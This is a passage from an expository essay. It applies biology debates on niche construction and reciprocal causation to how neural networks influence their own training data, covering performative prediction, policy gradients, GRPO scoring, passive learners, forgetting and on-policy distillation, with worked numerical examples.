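Scholl and Pigliucci offer probably the best of the defences, and it gives the critics much of what they wanted. They keep what they call a lean version of Mayr's distinction, in which the how-question and the why-question call for different comparisons. To explain how a bird flies south, researchers compare it with an otherwise identical bird that lacks the same nerve circuits and does not fly south. To explain why, they compare these birds with a population that has a different history of selection and does not fly south.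 Scholl and Pigliucci add that development can help to answer either question. Laland and colleagues had attacked the rule that it could not, so the two sides now disagree mostly about what Mayr meant.

### Why the same facts persuade different people

Biologists agree that beavers change their surroundings, yet the argument over niche construction has lasted a long time. In *Niche Construction and Conceptual Change in Evolutionary Biology*, Uller and Helanterä (2017) trace this to an assumption that many biologists make without noticing. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. The standard theory treats these as nearly independent processes, each of which acts on the output of the previous one but is not itself changed by it.

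They compare the standard view to three people painting a house. One buys the paint, another mixes it and a third applies it, each with separate instructions. The choice of paint affects the colour of the house but not how the third person handles a brush. Similarly, on the standard view, mutation supplies variants regardless of which ones selection favours, and inheritance passes on whichever genes survive.

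Someone who accepts this picture can admit any amount of niche construction and still attribute its benefits to selection alone. Suppose burrows regularly benefit the animals that dig them. On this view, the benefit would be a coincidence, and would not persist, unless selection had favoured genes for digging good burrows. Someone who thinks the three processes interfere with one another has no reason to argue this way, and may start the explanation with the burrow.

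Uller and Helanterä test the assumption on an example that seems to fit it well. Mice on Florida's sand dunes are pale because of a change to a single letter of their DNA, and predators find pale mice harder to see on sand. In this account, mutation, survival and inheritance have separate roles. But those roles are harder to separate if the question is why the mice match their background. A mouse can't change its coat, but it can move to paler ground, behave more cautiously, or raise its young in a safer nest, and each of these changes how much its colour helps it survive.

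They describe what mice can do but don't measure how much of the match between coat and sand comes from mice choosing where to live. The example does show that the answer can depend on the question, since selection on a mutation may be enough to explain a pale coat but not why pale mice live on pale sand.

Haddad also thinks the two camps are explaining different things, because their explanations differ in timescale and in grain, meaning how much detail they contain. Standard theory mostly explains how gene frequencies change in whole populations over long periods. The critics mostly start from the lifetimes of individuals and work up to longer periods. Both can speak of reciprocal causation, and Haddad sees no need to choose between them. A biologist who follows a family of beavers as its pond deepens and one who follows gene frequencies over ten thousand years can both be right.

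The division is less clean than this suggests. Haddad admits in a note that most models of niche construction come from population genetics, so the critics' own mathematics is coarse-grained. The proposal also doesn't establish whether a particular feedback is strong enough to matter, though fixing the period and the level of detail first, as it recommends, is a sensible way to find out. The period matters because a pond that lasts a beaver's whole life may still be too brief to affect the evolution of beavers' teeth.

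### Can a part cause the whole?

Hazelwood makes a more radical objection in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, which separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim, which Hazelwood calls unobjectionable, is that organisms and their environments affect each other, as when a person builds a fire and the fire keeps the person warm. The strong claim is that two processes, niche construction and natural selection, cause each other, and Hazelwood argues that they cannot.

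The argument depends on what natural selection is. Many philosophers hold that it happens to populations, when variation in fitness among the members changes how common their traits are. But a population does nothing beyond what its members do, so their eating, mating, building and dying together make up the process of selection. Hazelwood compares this to the temperature of a gas. The temperature would be different if the molecules moved faster, but it consists of their motion and so isn't caused by it. Likewise, if building a dam is part of selection, it cannot also cause selection.

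Hazelwood tries out a reply based on a popular theory of causes, on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y, provided that X and Y can be set separately. Total cholesterol fails the second condition, because nobody can change one kind of cholesterol while holding the total and all the other kinds fixed. Hazelwood thinks that digging and selection fail it too. In one example, three types of animal, A, B and C, do equally well until one animal of type A alters the soil by digging. A now does better than B, B does better than C, and eventually C dies out. The digging seems to meet the first condition, but it fails the second because altering the soil already alters the differences in fitness, which are part of the selection.

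There are two ways to reject the premise, and Hazelwood finds neither helpful. Some philosophers regard natural selection as a statistical summary of births and deaths, but a summary causes nothing, so it can't be half of a causal loop. Others locate selection in single individuals. Hazelwood replies that selection requires some animals to be fitter than others, and a single animal can't be fitter or less fit without others to compare it with.

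The argument is most convincing when the building and the difference in fitness occur at about the same time, as in the soil example, and less so when they are far apart. If beavers built a dam forty years ago and died, and the lake now favours some of their descendants over others, it is odd to call the building part of today's selection. Hazelwood treats fitness as a probability about the future, which places the effect earlier, but it is not obvious how this would work for beavers that had not been conceived when the dam was built.

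In any case, Hazelwood allows that digging caused the later change in how common A, B and C were, and therefore counts niche construction as a genuine evolutionary process. The weak claim also still holds, and it is enough for most purposes. It requires only that the loop run through particular things at particular times, from these beavers to this lake to the beavers that grow up beside it.

### Four questions to put to a case

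Given these replies, it is not enough to point to a loop, because loops are everywhere, or to dismiss one by pointing to earlier selection. The replies leave four questions whose answers can differ from case to case, and none of them requires an opinion on whether evolutionary theory needs reform.

*Does what is favoured depend on the organism's behaviour?* This test comes from Svensson's examples of frequency dependence. One imagines the organisms behaving differently, or being different, and asks whether the same variant would still do as well. It would for the warbler facing winter but not for the sex ratio, so what is favoured depends on the organisms only in the second case. For a neural network, the question is whether the same output would have received the same loss or reward if the network had behaved differently up to then.

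*Does the organism change what is favoured, or only which variants are available?* Scholl and Pigliucci raise this question with salamanders, which influenced their own evolution through the kinds of feet they could grow, without changing their surroundings. The two effects are easy to confuse because either can send a population in an unexpected direction. A biologist can tell them apart by supplying the missing variant. If a salamander with the other kind of foot would do as well or better, it was absent because the variant was unavailable. If it would do badly in conditions that earlier salamanders had created, those salamanders had changed what was favoured. The same question arises when a policy never tries some method, and an engineer could answer it by writing an attempt that uses the method and seeing how the grader scores it.

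*Does the change last long enough to affect later selection?* Uller and Helanterä stress persistence in their account of ecological inheritance, but how long is enough varies, as Haddad's point about timescales explains. Suppose that burrowing adds 8 units of moisture to the soil, and that half of the extra moisture drains away in each generation after the animals stop digging. After three generations, 1 unit is left. A trait that responds to selection within two generations might still evolve because of the old burrows, while one that needs fifty would hardly be affected. In training, the relevant period is the number of weight updates over which a change in the data, the opponent or the grader persists.

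*Does the change add direction that earlier selection does not already explain?* The critics set themselves this test when they conceded that some loops are only one-way causation repeated, and Dawkins's dam shows why it is needed. It is the hardest of the four to answer. Ideally, one would compare populations with the same history of selection, only some of which then altered their surroundings. Dairy farming comes fairly close, because human groups with much the same inherited ability to learn took up different ways of getting food. The beaver's case is less clear, because past selection explains the dam much better than it explains all the lake's later effects on beavers. For a network, the designers' choices and any previous training count as earlier selection. If those already determine where the network will end up, its own behaviour may be part of the causal chain without explaining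 the direction of the change.

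## Finding where a network acts back on its own training

To answer any of the four questions, we need to know which parts of a training run depend on the network. A causal graph shows these dependencies. It has a node for each quantity, and an arrow from A to B if changing A, with everything else held fixed, would change B. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases such graphs on interventions, in which someone overrides the rule that normally sets A, sets A by hand and checks whether B changes.

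### One copy of everything per step

If a network's outputs become its training data, the weights affect the data and the data affect the weights. A graph with one node for each would go round in a circle. The cure is to draw a fresh copy of every node for every step of training, much as Laland and colleagues drew a new row of genes, traits and environment for each generation. Write θ_t for the weights at step t and B_t for the batch of examples in that step. A network that produces all its own examples then gives

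θ_0 → B_0 → θ_1 → B_1 → θ_2 → …

with an extra arrow from each θ to the next, because a gradient step adjusts the old weights instead of starting afresh. Every arrow points forward in time, so no cycle remains. The weights at step 0 help to cause the batch at step 0, which helps to cause the weights at step 1. This is the weak kind of reciprocal causation that even Hazelwood accepts.

When the corpus is fixed, meaning that engineers gathered the text in advance, arrows run from the corpus to every batch (B_0, B_1 and so on) and from each batch to the next weights. No arrow runs from any θ to any B.

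One can draw the graph of a real run by taking a single update, listing everything that went into it and tracing where each item came from. How far forward the arrows reach also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) contrasts a model that learns only from its own latest outputs with a series of models whose training data accumulate, so that an arrow runs from every model to every later one. Older data can also affect later updates within a single run. The game-playing networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) learned from a store of the latest million moves, so a move could turn up in a batch long after the weights that chose it had changed.

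### Samples, tasks and grades

The most familiar arrow runs from the network to the samples, and reinforcement learning has it by design.

A network can also affect its own training by changing its task or its opponent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The rules never change, but the reward for a move depends on what the program did earlier.

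The arrow to the grade is easier to miss, because it can exist even when the grader is a fixed program that only checks whether an answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists several algorithms that adjust the raw reward by p, the network's current success rate on the problem. In one of them, MaxRL, a correct answer counts for (1 − p)/p, which is 9 if the network solves the problem one time in ten and 1 if it solves it half the time. Some simpler algorithms only subtract p from the reward. When the samples are the network's own, that subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, so the arrow exists but hardly matters.

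Some of a network's effects on its training data pass through people. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) sorts such loops by what a system's decisions change. For example, a recommender system may alter how long someone spends on an item, and so alter the recorded data, even if that person's interests stay the same. But a change in the data does not by itself show that the system caused it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a crash predictor trained in summer will be used on snowy roads in winter, a change the predictor did not cause. A collision alarm that works, however, prevents some of the crashes it predicts and so changes its own future data.

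### Is all training reciprocal?

Someone could object that these arrows don't mark a real boundary. Every gradient depends on the current weights, so a network always influences its own next update, even when the corpus is fixed.

The premise is true. In the toy network with a single weight, the gradient shrinks from −16 to −9.6 after the first step, so the weight affects the size of the next step. But the training example doesn't change. It is still an input of 2 with a desired output of 6. In the graph, the objection concerns the arrow from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, whereas reciprocal causation needs an arrow from θ_t to the data or to some other part of the signal. In Lewontin's equations, this is the difference between O appearing in f and O appearing in g. If affecting its own next change were enough, a marble rolling into a bowl would also count as reciprocal, because its position affects how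 it moves next, even though the bowl stays the same.

To check whether a network's weights influence its training data, engineers can train two networks with different starting weights on the same corpus, shuffled in the same order. If batch 500 is identical for both, the weights have no influence on the data. If the engineers instead pick each batch from the passages that the network currently predicts worst, batch 500 will differ between the two networks. The weights then influence the data, but only by changing how often each passage appears, without changing the text.

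The objection is partly right, because what a network learns from an example depends on what it has already learned. Two networks can therefore develop differently on identical data, much as developmental bias can steer evolution.

### Data that respond to the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics for data that respond to the model in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ. With a fixed corpus, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

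The usual way to cope with shifting data is to retrain, which means collecting data from D(θ_t), finding the weights that do best on those data, deploying the new model and repeating. A stable point is a model that is already the best one for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining doesn't change it. The optimum is the model with the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment. A stable point can be far from the optimum.

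Suppose a video platform has to decide how prominently to show a certain video. Let θ be its prominence and z the viewers' interest, and let the loss be

θ²/2 − zθ

The term zθ is the benefit of showing this video, and θ²/2 is the loss from taking space from other videos. Exposure makes viewers more interested, so z averages 1 + 0.25θ.

For any fixed average interest m, the best prominence is θ = m. A platform that starts at θ = 0 measures an average interest of 1 and sets θ to 1. Average interest then rises to 1.25, so the next round sets θ to 1.25, and the round after that sets it to 1.3125. The sequence tends to 4/3, where the average interest is also 4/3, so retraining no longer changes θ.

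To find the optimum, put the response into the loss before minimising. The average loss becomes

θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ

which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss there is −1, compared with about −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining would not keep the better setting even if someone chose it by hand. At θ = 2 interest averages 1.5, so the next round would lower θ to 1.5 and later rounds would take it back towards 4/3.

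Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the weights. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights or the data change. In the video example, ε is 0.25 (if exposure shifts everyone's interest equally) and γ and β are both 1. The condition holds, and each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to a quarter of its previous value. If interest averaged 1 + 1.5θ instead, retraining from 0 would give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger values.

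Sometimes no stable point exists. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 0 and 1, without ever settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can also be several stable points. The starting weights may then help determine where training ends.

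Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that a stable model can even have the highest possible average loss. This happens in a variant of the video example with the same loss, where θ is limited to values between −1 and 1 and z averages 0.75θ. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then about 0.56, and tends to 0. But the average loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

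The convergence theorem does not directly cover large neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) instead tracks the model's predictions, assuming that each round of retraining fits the new data fully. If the target is a fixed part plus some multiple of the current prediction, that multiple is the strength of the network's influence. It can be calculated from three successive models by dividing the second change in prediction by the first. In the video example, these changes are 1 and 0.25, so the strength is 0.25. This is an easy way to measure the influence, but it fails if the influence or the fixed part changes between rounds.

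### Credit for changing the data

The gap between 4/3 and 2 separates two kinds of learner with exactly the same arrow from model to data. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) explains the gap by splitting the gradient of the average loss into two terms, called here the fitting part and the shifting part. The fitting part measures how the loss changes with the model while the data stay fixed, and the shifting part measures how it changes because the data move.

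In the video example, the fitting part is 0.75θ − 1 and the shifting part is −0.25θ. At θ = 4/3 the fitting part is zero, so retraining stops, although the shifting part is −1/3 and a higher θ would still lower the loss. At θ = 2 the parts are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel.

Retraining uses only the fitting part. It adapts θ to data that the model has changed, but no update changes θ because of the effect that the new value will have on the data. The model's influence on its data is then uncredited. Influence is credited when the update includes the shifting part, as in the algorithm of Izzo and colleagues, which estimates that part from how the data moved over recent updates. Uncredited influence still affects the result of training, since the platform would have stopped at 1 if viewers had not responded.

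Policy-gradient learning, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that adjusts a policy's probabilities directly, credits the network for its influence on the samples. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the network gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The average reward is the sum of π_θ(y) r(y) over all answers. If a fixed checker sets r(y), the weights affect this sum only through how often each answer appears. There is no fitting part, and the whole gradient comes from the shift in the samples:

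gradient = average, over answers y from the network, of r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)

Suppose a network gets a problem right with probability 0.25, and one weight equals the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Raising the weight increases the log-probability of a right answer at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average of reward times rate is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. This is positive, so training raises the weight and makes the right answer more likely.

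If the same network is trained to imitate all its own answers, each one counts equally, as if r(y) were always 1. The average is then 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, because the network is already the best possible model of its own outputs. Hardt likewise concludes that a language model that learns only from itself does not change when it has unlimited samples.

The optimum for a credited version of this imitation would be complete repetition, because a network that always gives the same answer is the easiest to predict. Ordinary retraining on outputs has no update that favours repetition for this reason. If a network retrained this way still loses diversity, the loss must have another cause, such as the limited number of samples.

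The name of the method is not a reliable guide here. If the engineers throw away the wrong answers and train the network to imitate the right ones, the average is 0.19 again, because the filter supplies the credit even though the training looks like plain imitation.

The absence of a gap does not rule out influence either. Suppose the platform only wants to predict interest, and its loss is (z − θ)²/2. Retraining takes the same steps to 4/3, but 4/3 is now also the optimum, provided the spread of z does not depend on θ. At that point θ equals the mean of z, so moving the data cannot reduce the expected loss further.

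Each arrow also needs its own mark showing whether the learner gets credit for that effect. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the learner is meant to maximise only the current round's reward. Its update credits it for its current move, but not for the opponent that this move creates for the next round. An extra layer of training that copies the more successful learners can restore that credit.

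Kenton and colleagues propose a related test of whether a system directs its influence at something, which is to change how its actions affect the world and see whether it comes to act differently. They argue that a policy with fixed weights generally fails, while the training process that produced it passes. In this simple form, the test does not show whether a system gets credit for moving the data. The retraining platform gets no such credit, yet it would pass, because it would end up at about 1.11 instead of 1.33 if viewers' response to exposure fell from 0.25 to 0.1.

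There is some evidence that learning from its own responses has a detectable effect on a network. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that the first phase of training gives a language model no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs, and that later training on its own responses changes this. They found that after this later training, models had three to four times lower entropy (a measure of uncertainty) when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. This fits the distinction, but later training also differs from the first phase in other ways, so the finding does not isolate the effect of credit.

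### Three interventions

An engineer can usually tell from the code whether an arrow exists in the causal graph, but finding out how much it matters takes an experiment that cuts or redirects it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains that setting the recommendations by hand removes the arrow that normally runs to them from the previous model, which breaks the loop there.

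Engineers can *freeze the generator* by copying the network at some step and using the copy, which is never updated, to produce all further samples. The original keeps learning from these samples, but its later weights have no effect on the data. If the platform froze the source of its data at θ = 0, average interest would stay at 1 and the learner would stop at 1, so the arrow accounts for the remaining third. Ostrovski and colleagues used this design with game-playing networks. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) used a frozen model to write text for a separate learner, to test whether machine-written text is poor training material even when the learner cannot affect what comes next. A frozen generator never improves, so a learner that falls behind may have needed either better data or data that responded to its own mistakes.

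*Training a second network on the first one's data* helps to separate those two possibilities. Ostrovski and colleagues started two networks from different random weights and trained them on the same batches in the same order, but only the first network played. The second network's data therefore improved over time but did not depend on what it learned. This design was modeled on a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which the movements of one young animal determined what both it and a second animal saw. Ostrovski and colleagues' second networks generally did much worse than the first, whereas Sheng and colleagues' language models largely kept up by imitating saved answers.

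The second network must differ from the first in some way, because with the same starting weights, batches, grades and update rule, and no randomness, it would repeat the original run. The engineers also have to decide whose success rate sets the grades. A policy-gradient update assumes that the samples come from the network being updated. When they come from another network, the formula no longer gives the gradient of the learner's own reward, so poor results may reflect the wrong formula as well as the learner's loss of influence over its training data.

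In the video example, freezing and copying give different answers. A second learner that started at θ = 5 and retrained on the first one's data would go to 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, just like the first. The data therefore have the same effect on a learner that did not produce them, even though freezing the generator shows that the arrow affects where learning ends.

Engineers can swap in a different network to generate the samples while keeping the learner, the tasks and the grader the same. If the data came from a platform that always kept θ at 4, interest would average 2 and the learner would go to 2. With a language model, the swap can help trace the source of a habit such as ending every answer with a question. If the habit appears with one generator and disappears with another, it probably came through the samples. If it appears with both, the grader or the tasks are more likely sources. The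 engineers can also mix samples from the two generators in different proportions to see how much of its own data a network needs.

Replacing a learner's past self with an unrelated opponent, or one judge with another, tests the other causal links in the same way. Krueger and colleagues tried a variant in which several learners rotate through copies of the same environment. Each learner still encounters an altered environment, but other learners made most of the changes. In any swap, the substitute should perform about as well as the original, because otherwise a change in the learner may only reflect better or worse training material.

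## Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The model learns from its own answers, so its weights affect its training data at every step. But the program that checks the answers is usually fixed, so one could argue that this is ordinary selection and not reciprocal causation.

### The policy gradient

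The policy-gradient formula comes from the average reward, J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With a fixed checker, only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a language model has far too many possible answers. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π ∇ log π, and the sum becomes

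∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)

This is the average of r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) over answers drawn from the network itself, so we can estimate it from a few samples. For each sampled answer, we find the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable, then take a step in that direction in proportion to the reward.

The smallest case has two possible answers, A and B, and one adjustable number, the logit x, which is the logarithm of the odds of A. Let π be the probability of A. Raising x increases the log-probability of A at the rate 1 − π and lowers that of B at the rate π. A turns up with probability π and B with probability 1 − π, so the expected signal is

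π(1 − π)r_A − (1 − π)π r_B = π(1 − π)(r_A − r_B)

At π = 0.5 the signal is 0.25 of the difference in reward. At π = 0.01 it is about 0.0099 of the difference, roughly 25 times weaker, even though the difference itself hasn't changed. If the network were instead trained to imitate a teacher that always gave answer A, the signal would be 1 − π, which is 0.99 at π = 0.01. A network that learns from its own attempts gets a hundredth of that because it samples A only once in a hundred attempts.

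### Scores relative to a group

Many training runs use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. The network writes a group of answers to each problem, and every answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With eight answers, and a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the scores are:

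| Right answers out of eight | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The same right answer, scored by the same checker, is reinforced more than four times as strongly when two of the eight attempts are right as when seven are. A group that is all right or all wrong teaches the network nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this removes the training signal from exactly the problems just beyond the model's reach. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

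So the network does influence its grades, but in a limited way. Within a group, a right answer scores at least as well as a wrong one, whatever the network's success rate. The success rate does change how much each problem contributes to the update, which can affect the direction of training when the same weights are used for many problems. Suppose quick guessing is rewarded on easy problems and careful checking on hard ones. Once the network gets all the easy problems right, they drop out of the update, and training favors careful checking.

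### The case for ordinary selection

A defender of the one-way picture can make a strong argument from the two-answer case. Suppose that A and B are gene variants, and that r_A and r_B measure how well their carriers reproduce. According to the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, a variant's share of the population grows in proportion to the share it already has and to its advantage over the average, r̄:

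dπ/dt = π(r_A − r̄)

Since r̄ = πr_A + (1 − π)r_B, the right-hand side equals π(1 − π)(r_A − r_B). This is the same expression as the policy-gradient signal, but here it is the change in the probability π rather than in the logit x.

A method called the natural gradient removes that difference. It divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in x alters the output probabilities and here equals π(1 − π). The logit x then rises at the constant rate r_A − r_B. Because a small rise in x moves π by π(1 − π) times as much, π follows the replicator equation exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same result for any number of actions and describes ordinary gradient ascent as a "warped" version of it.

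The warping is large for rare answers. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability changes in proportion to the square of π(1 − π), and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same squared term in GRPO. At π = 0.01 and a reward difference of 1, the replicator equation gives a rate of 0.0099 and the ordinary gradient gives about 0.0001. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the natural gradient with a step-by-step version of selection that multiplies each probability by e raised to the action's value, then rescales them all to add up to 1. If A is worth 1 more than B, A's odds grow by a factor of e each round, and its probability rises from 1% to about 60% in five rounds.

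On this account, the policy supplies the variants and its current make-up sets the pace of change, as in any evolving population. A useful gene also spreads slowly while it is rare, but that doesn't mean the population has changed what selection favours. In *Rate or Fate?*, the scores set the direction of change, and the share of wrong answers shrinks as long as right answers score higher on average. In Lewontin's equations, the network appears in f, the rule for its own change, but not in g, the rule for change in its environment.

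The match is exact only if every answer has its own logit. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others. This complicates f but doesn't change the reward rule, so it doesn't weaken the defender's case.

### The policy chooses its situations

The critic replies that few interesting tasks consist of a single choice. An agent that repairs software reads files, edits them and runs tests, and each action determines what it sees next. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) writes PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, as a replicator equation for each situation the agent can be in. An action's fitness in a given situation is the total reward expected if the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy. So fitness depends on the policy, even though the reward rule is fixed.

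Suppose a model's first draft of a program passes the final check half the time. If the model runs some tests before submitting, it rewrites the draft, and the rewrite passes with probability q. If the model is bad at rewriting, with q = 0.2, training discourages running tests because the original draft is more likely to pass. If q = 0.8, training with the same checker encourages tests. This difference can also persist, because a model that rarely runs tests gets little practice at rewriting. Like the tropical butterflies with their warning patterns, two models could end up with opposite habits because they started with different ones.

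The defender can avoid this problem by counting the complete attempt as the variant. "Run the tests, then rewrite correctly" and "submit a correct draft" both earn a reward of 1 whatever else the model tends to do. Fitness is then constant again, and the policy affects only how common each kind of attempt is.

Both descriptions are correct, and they describe the same updates at different levels of detail. Looking at complete attempts is enough to explain why the average reward rose, but explaining why this model never runs tests requires the finer description, in which what training favours depends on what the model does. The case still differs from the beaver's lake, because only the change in the network's weights carries the effect forward. The next attempt starts from the same problem with the same checker.

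### Learners that never played

In an early test of how much it matters that the samples come from the learner itself, Ostrovski and colleagues trained passive learners on another network's moves in 57 Atari games. Unlike today's language models, these networks learned to estimate the value of each possible move and usually played the one with the highest estimate. After 100 million steps, the network that played and the passive learner disagreed about the best move in more than three quarters of situations on average.

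Different starting weights could explain some of that, so the researchers also copied a partly trained player, froze the original, and trained the copy on games the original went on to play. The copy started with all the original's skill and learned from games played exactly as it would have played them. Its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the gap to moves that the frozen player rarely makes. If a network that plays for itself overrates one of these moves, it will try the move, lose points and lower its estimate. The copy's data contain almost no examples of the move, so the same mistake goes uncorrected and lowers the copy's score when it has to play. Several results fit this explanation. The passive learners did better when the player made more random moves, and worse when they trained for longer on the same data. Replacing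 10–20% of their data with games of their own helped a great deal, and a half-and-half mixture removed the gap.

In these experiments, a network's influence on its data mainly helped correct its errors. This finding doesn't necessarily apply to language models that learn by imitation. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the player's outputs instead of estimating values itself, most of the performance gap between the two networks disappeared, though part of it remained in some games.

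### Forgetting less

Language models also lose less of what they already knew when they train on their own samples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger model on a robot task. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from an outside source. The two methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but fine-tuning weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

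In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with other models and tasks. When Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, learned to imitate a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 percentage points on a test of general knowledge but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. On an arithmetic game, it gained 25.5 points through imitation but lost 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points, again with no loss.

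Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in several ways, so both groups tried to isolate which one reduces forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods: GRPO, a simpler method that imitates only the model's own right answers, ordinary fine-tuning, and a method that learns from outside examples of both right and wrong answers. Only the two that used the model's own samples preserved old abilities. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO's scoring relative to a group was not responsible either, since an older method without it forgot about as little, though it also learned less.

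Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model's own right answers are close to what it would say anyway. Suppose a model gives one right answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only the right answers changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is then about 0.92. Training the model to copy a teacher that always gives the second answer would also produce a perfect score, but with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in language models.

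This explanation makes it harder to credit the network, because if closeness is what matters, the samples need not come from the learner. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image experiment by calculating the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing behavior and training on those. The network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. They also found that a model trained to imitate the outputs of a finished reinforcement-learning run retained as much as the model from that run.

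But freshness also matters. Chen and colleagues trained some models to imitate their own correct answers from before training began, which amounts to freezing the generator at step 0. These models still forgot a lot. When models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. A network's samples apparently have to be refreshed as it changes, but not at every update. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

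### A teacher's marks on the student's own text

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own samples with guidance from an outside teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it as a method in which the student model writes an answer and training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for each next token. The method is already in commercial use. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that the makers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 used it to merge five specialised models into one.

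*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual form of this training is a policy gradient, with the teacher's probabilities in the role of the reward. Written out in full, the score of an answer is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Here the grade depends on the student's behaviour, whereas a fixed checker gives an answer the same score however common it is. Suppose the teacher gives answer A with probability 0.6. A scores +1.10 if the student gives it with probability 0.2, but −0.29 if the student gives it with probability 0.8. The advantage of A shrinks as the student gives it more often and disappears when student and teacher give it with the same probability, much as the advantage of producing sons disappears when the sexes are equal in number.

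The student does little to set its own direction, however, because the score vanishes when its probability matches the teacher's, whatever outputs it produced along the way. Its own outputs matter mainly because training gives little signal on answers it rarely samples. If it gives A with probability 0.01, the expected signal on the logit is about 0.05, whereas imitating the teacher's own answers would give 0.59. A student can therefore settle on some of the teacher's ways of answering and miss others.

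The newest paper on this question, *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026), reports that training on saved student answers often works better than training on fresh ones, and recommends treating on-policy sampling as "a design choice rather than a default". This seems to conflict with the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw when models learned from their own old answers. The two results may be compatible, because a teacher that gives probabilities for every token supplies corrections that a list of right answers does not. The saved answers still resemble the student's writing, so the finding is evidence against the need for the student to keep influencing its data during training, but it doesn't settle whether training on text similar to the student's own helps.

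### When the attempts become alike

Training on a model's own attempts tends to make those attempts more uniform. Researchers usually measure this with entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly and zero when it is certain. For two options, entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which entropy fell from 0.97 to below 0.03 within 250 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over the same number of steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

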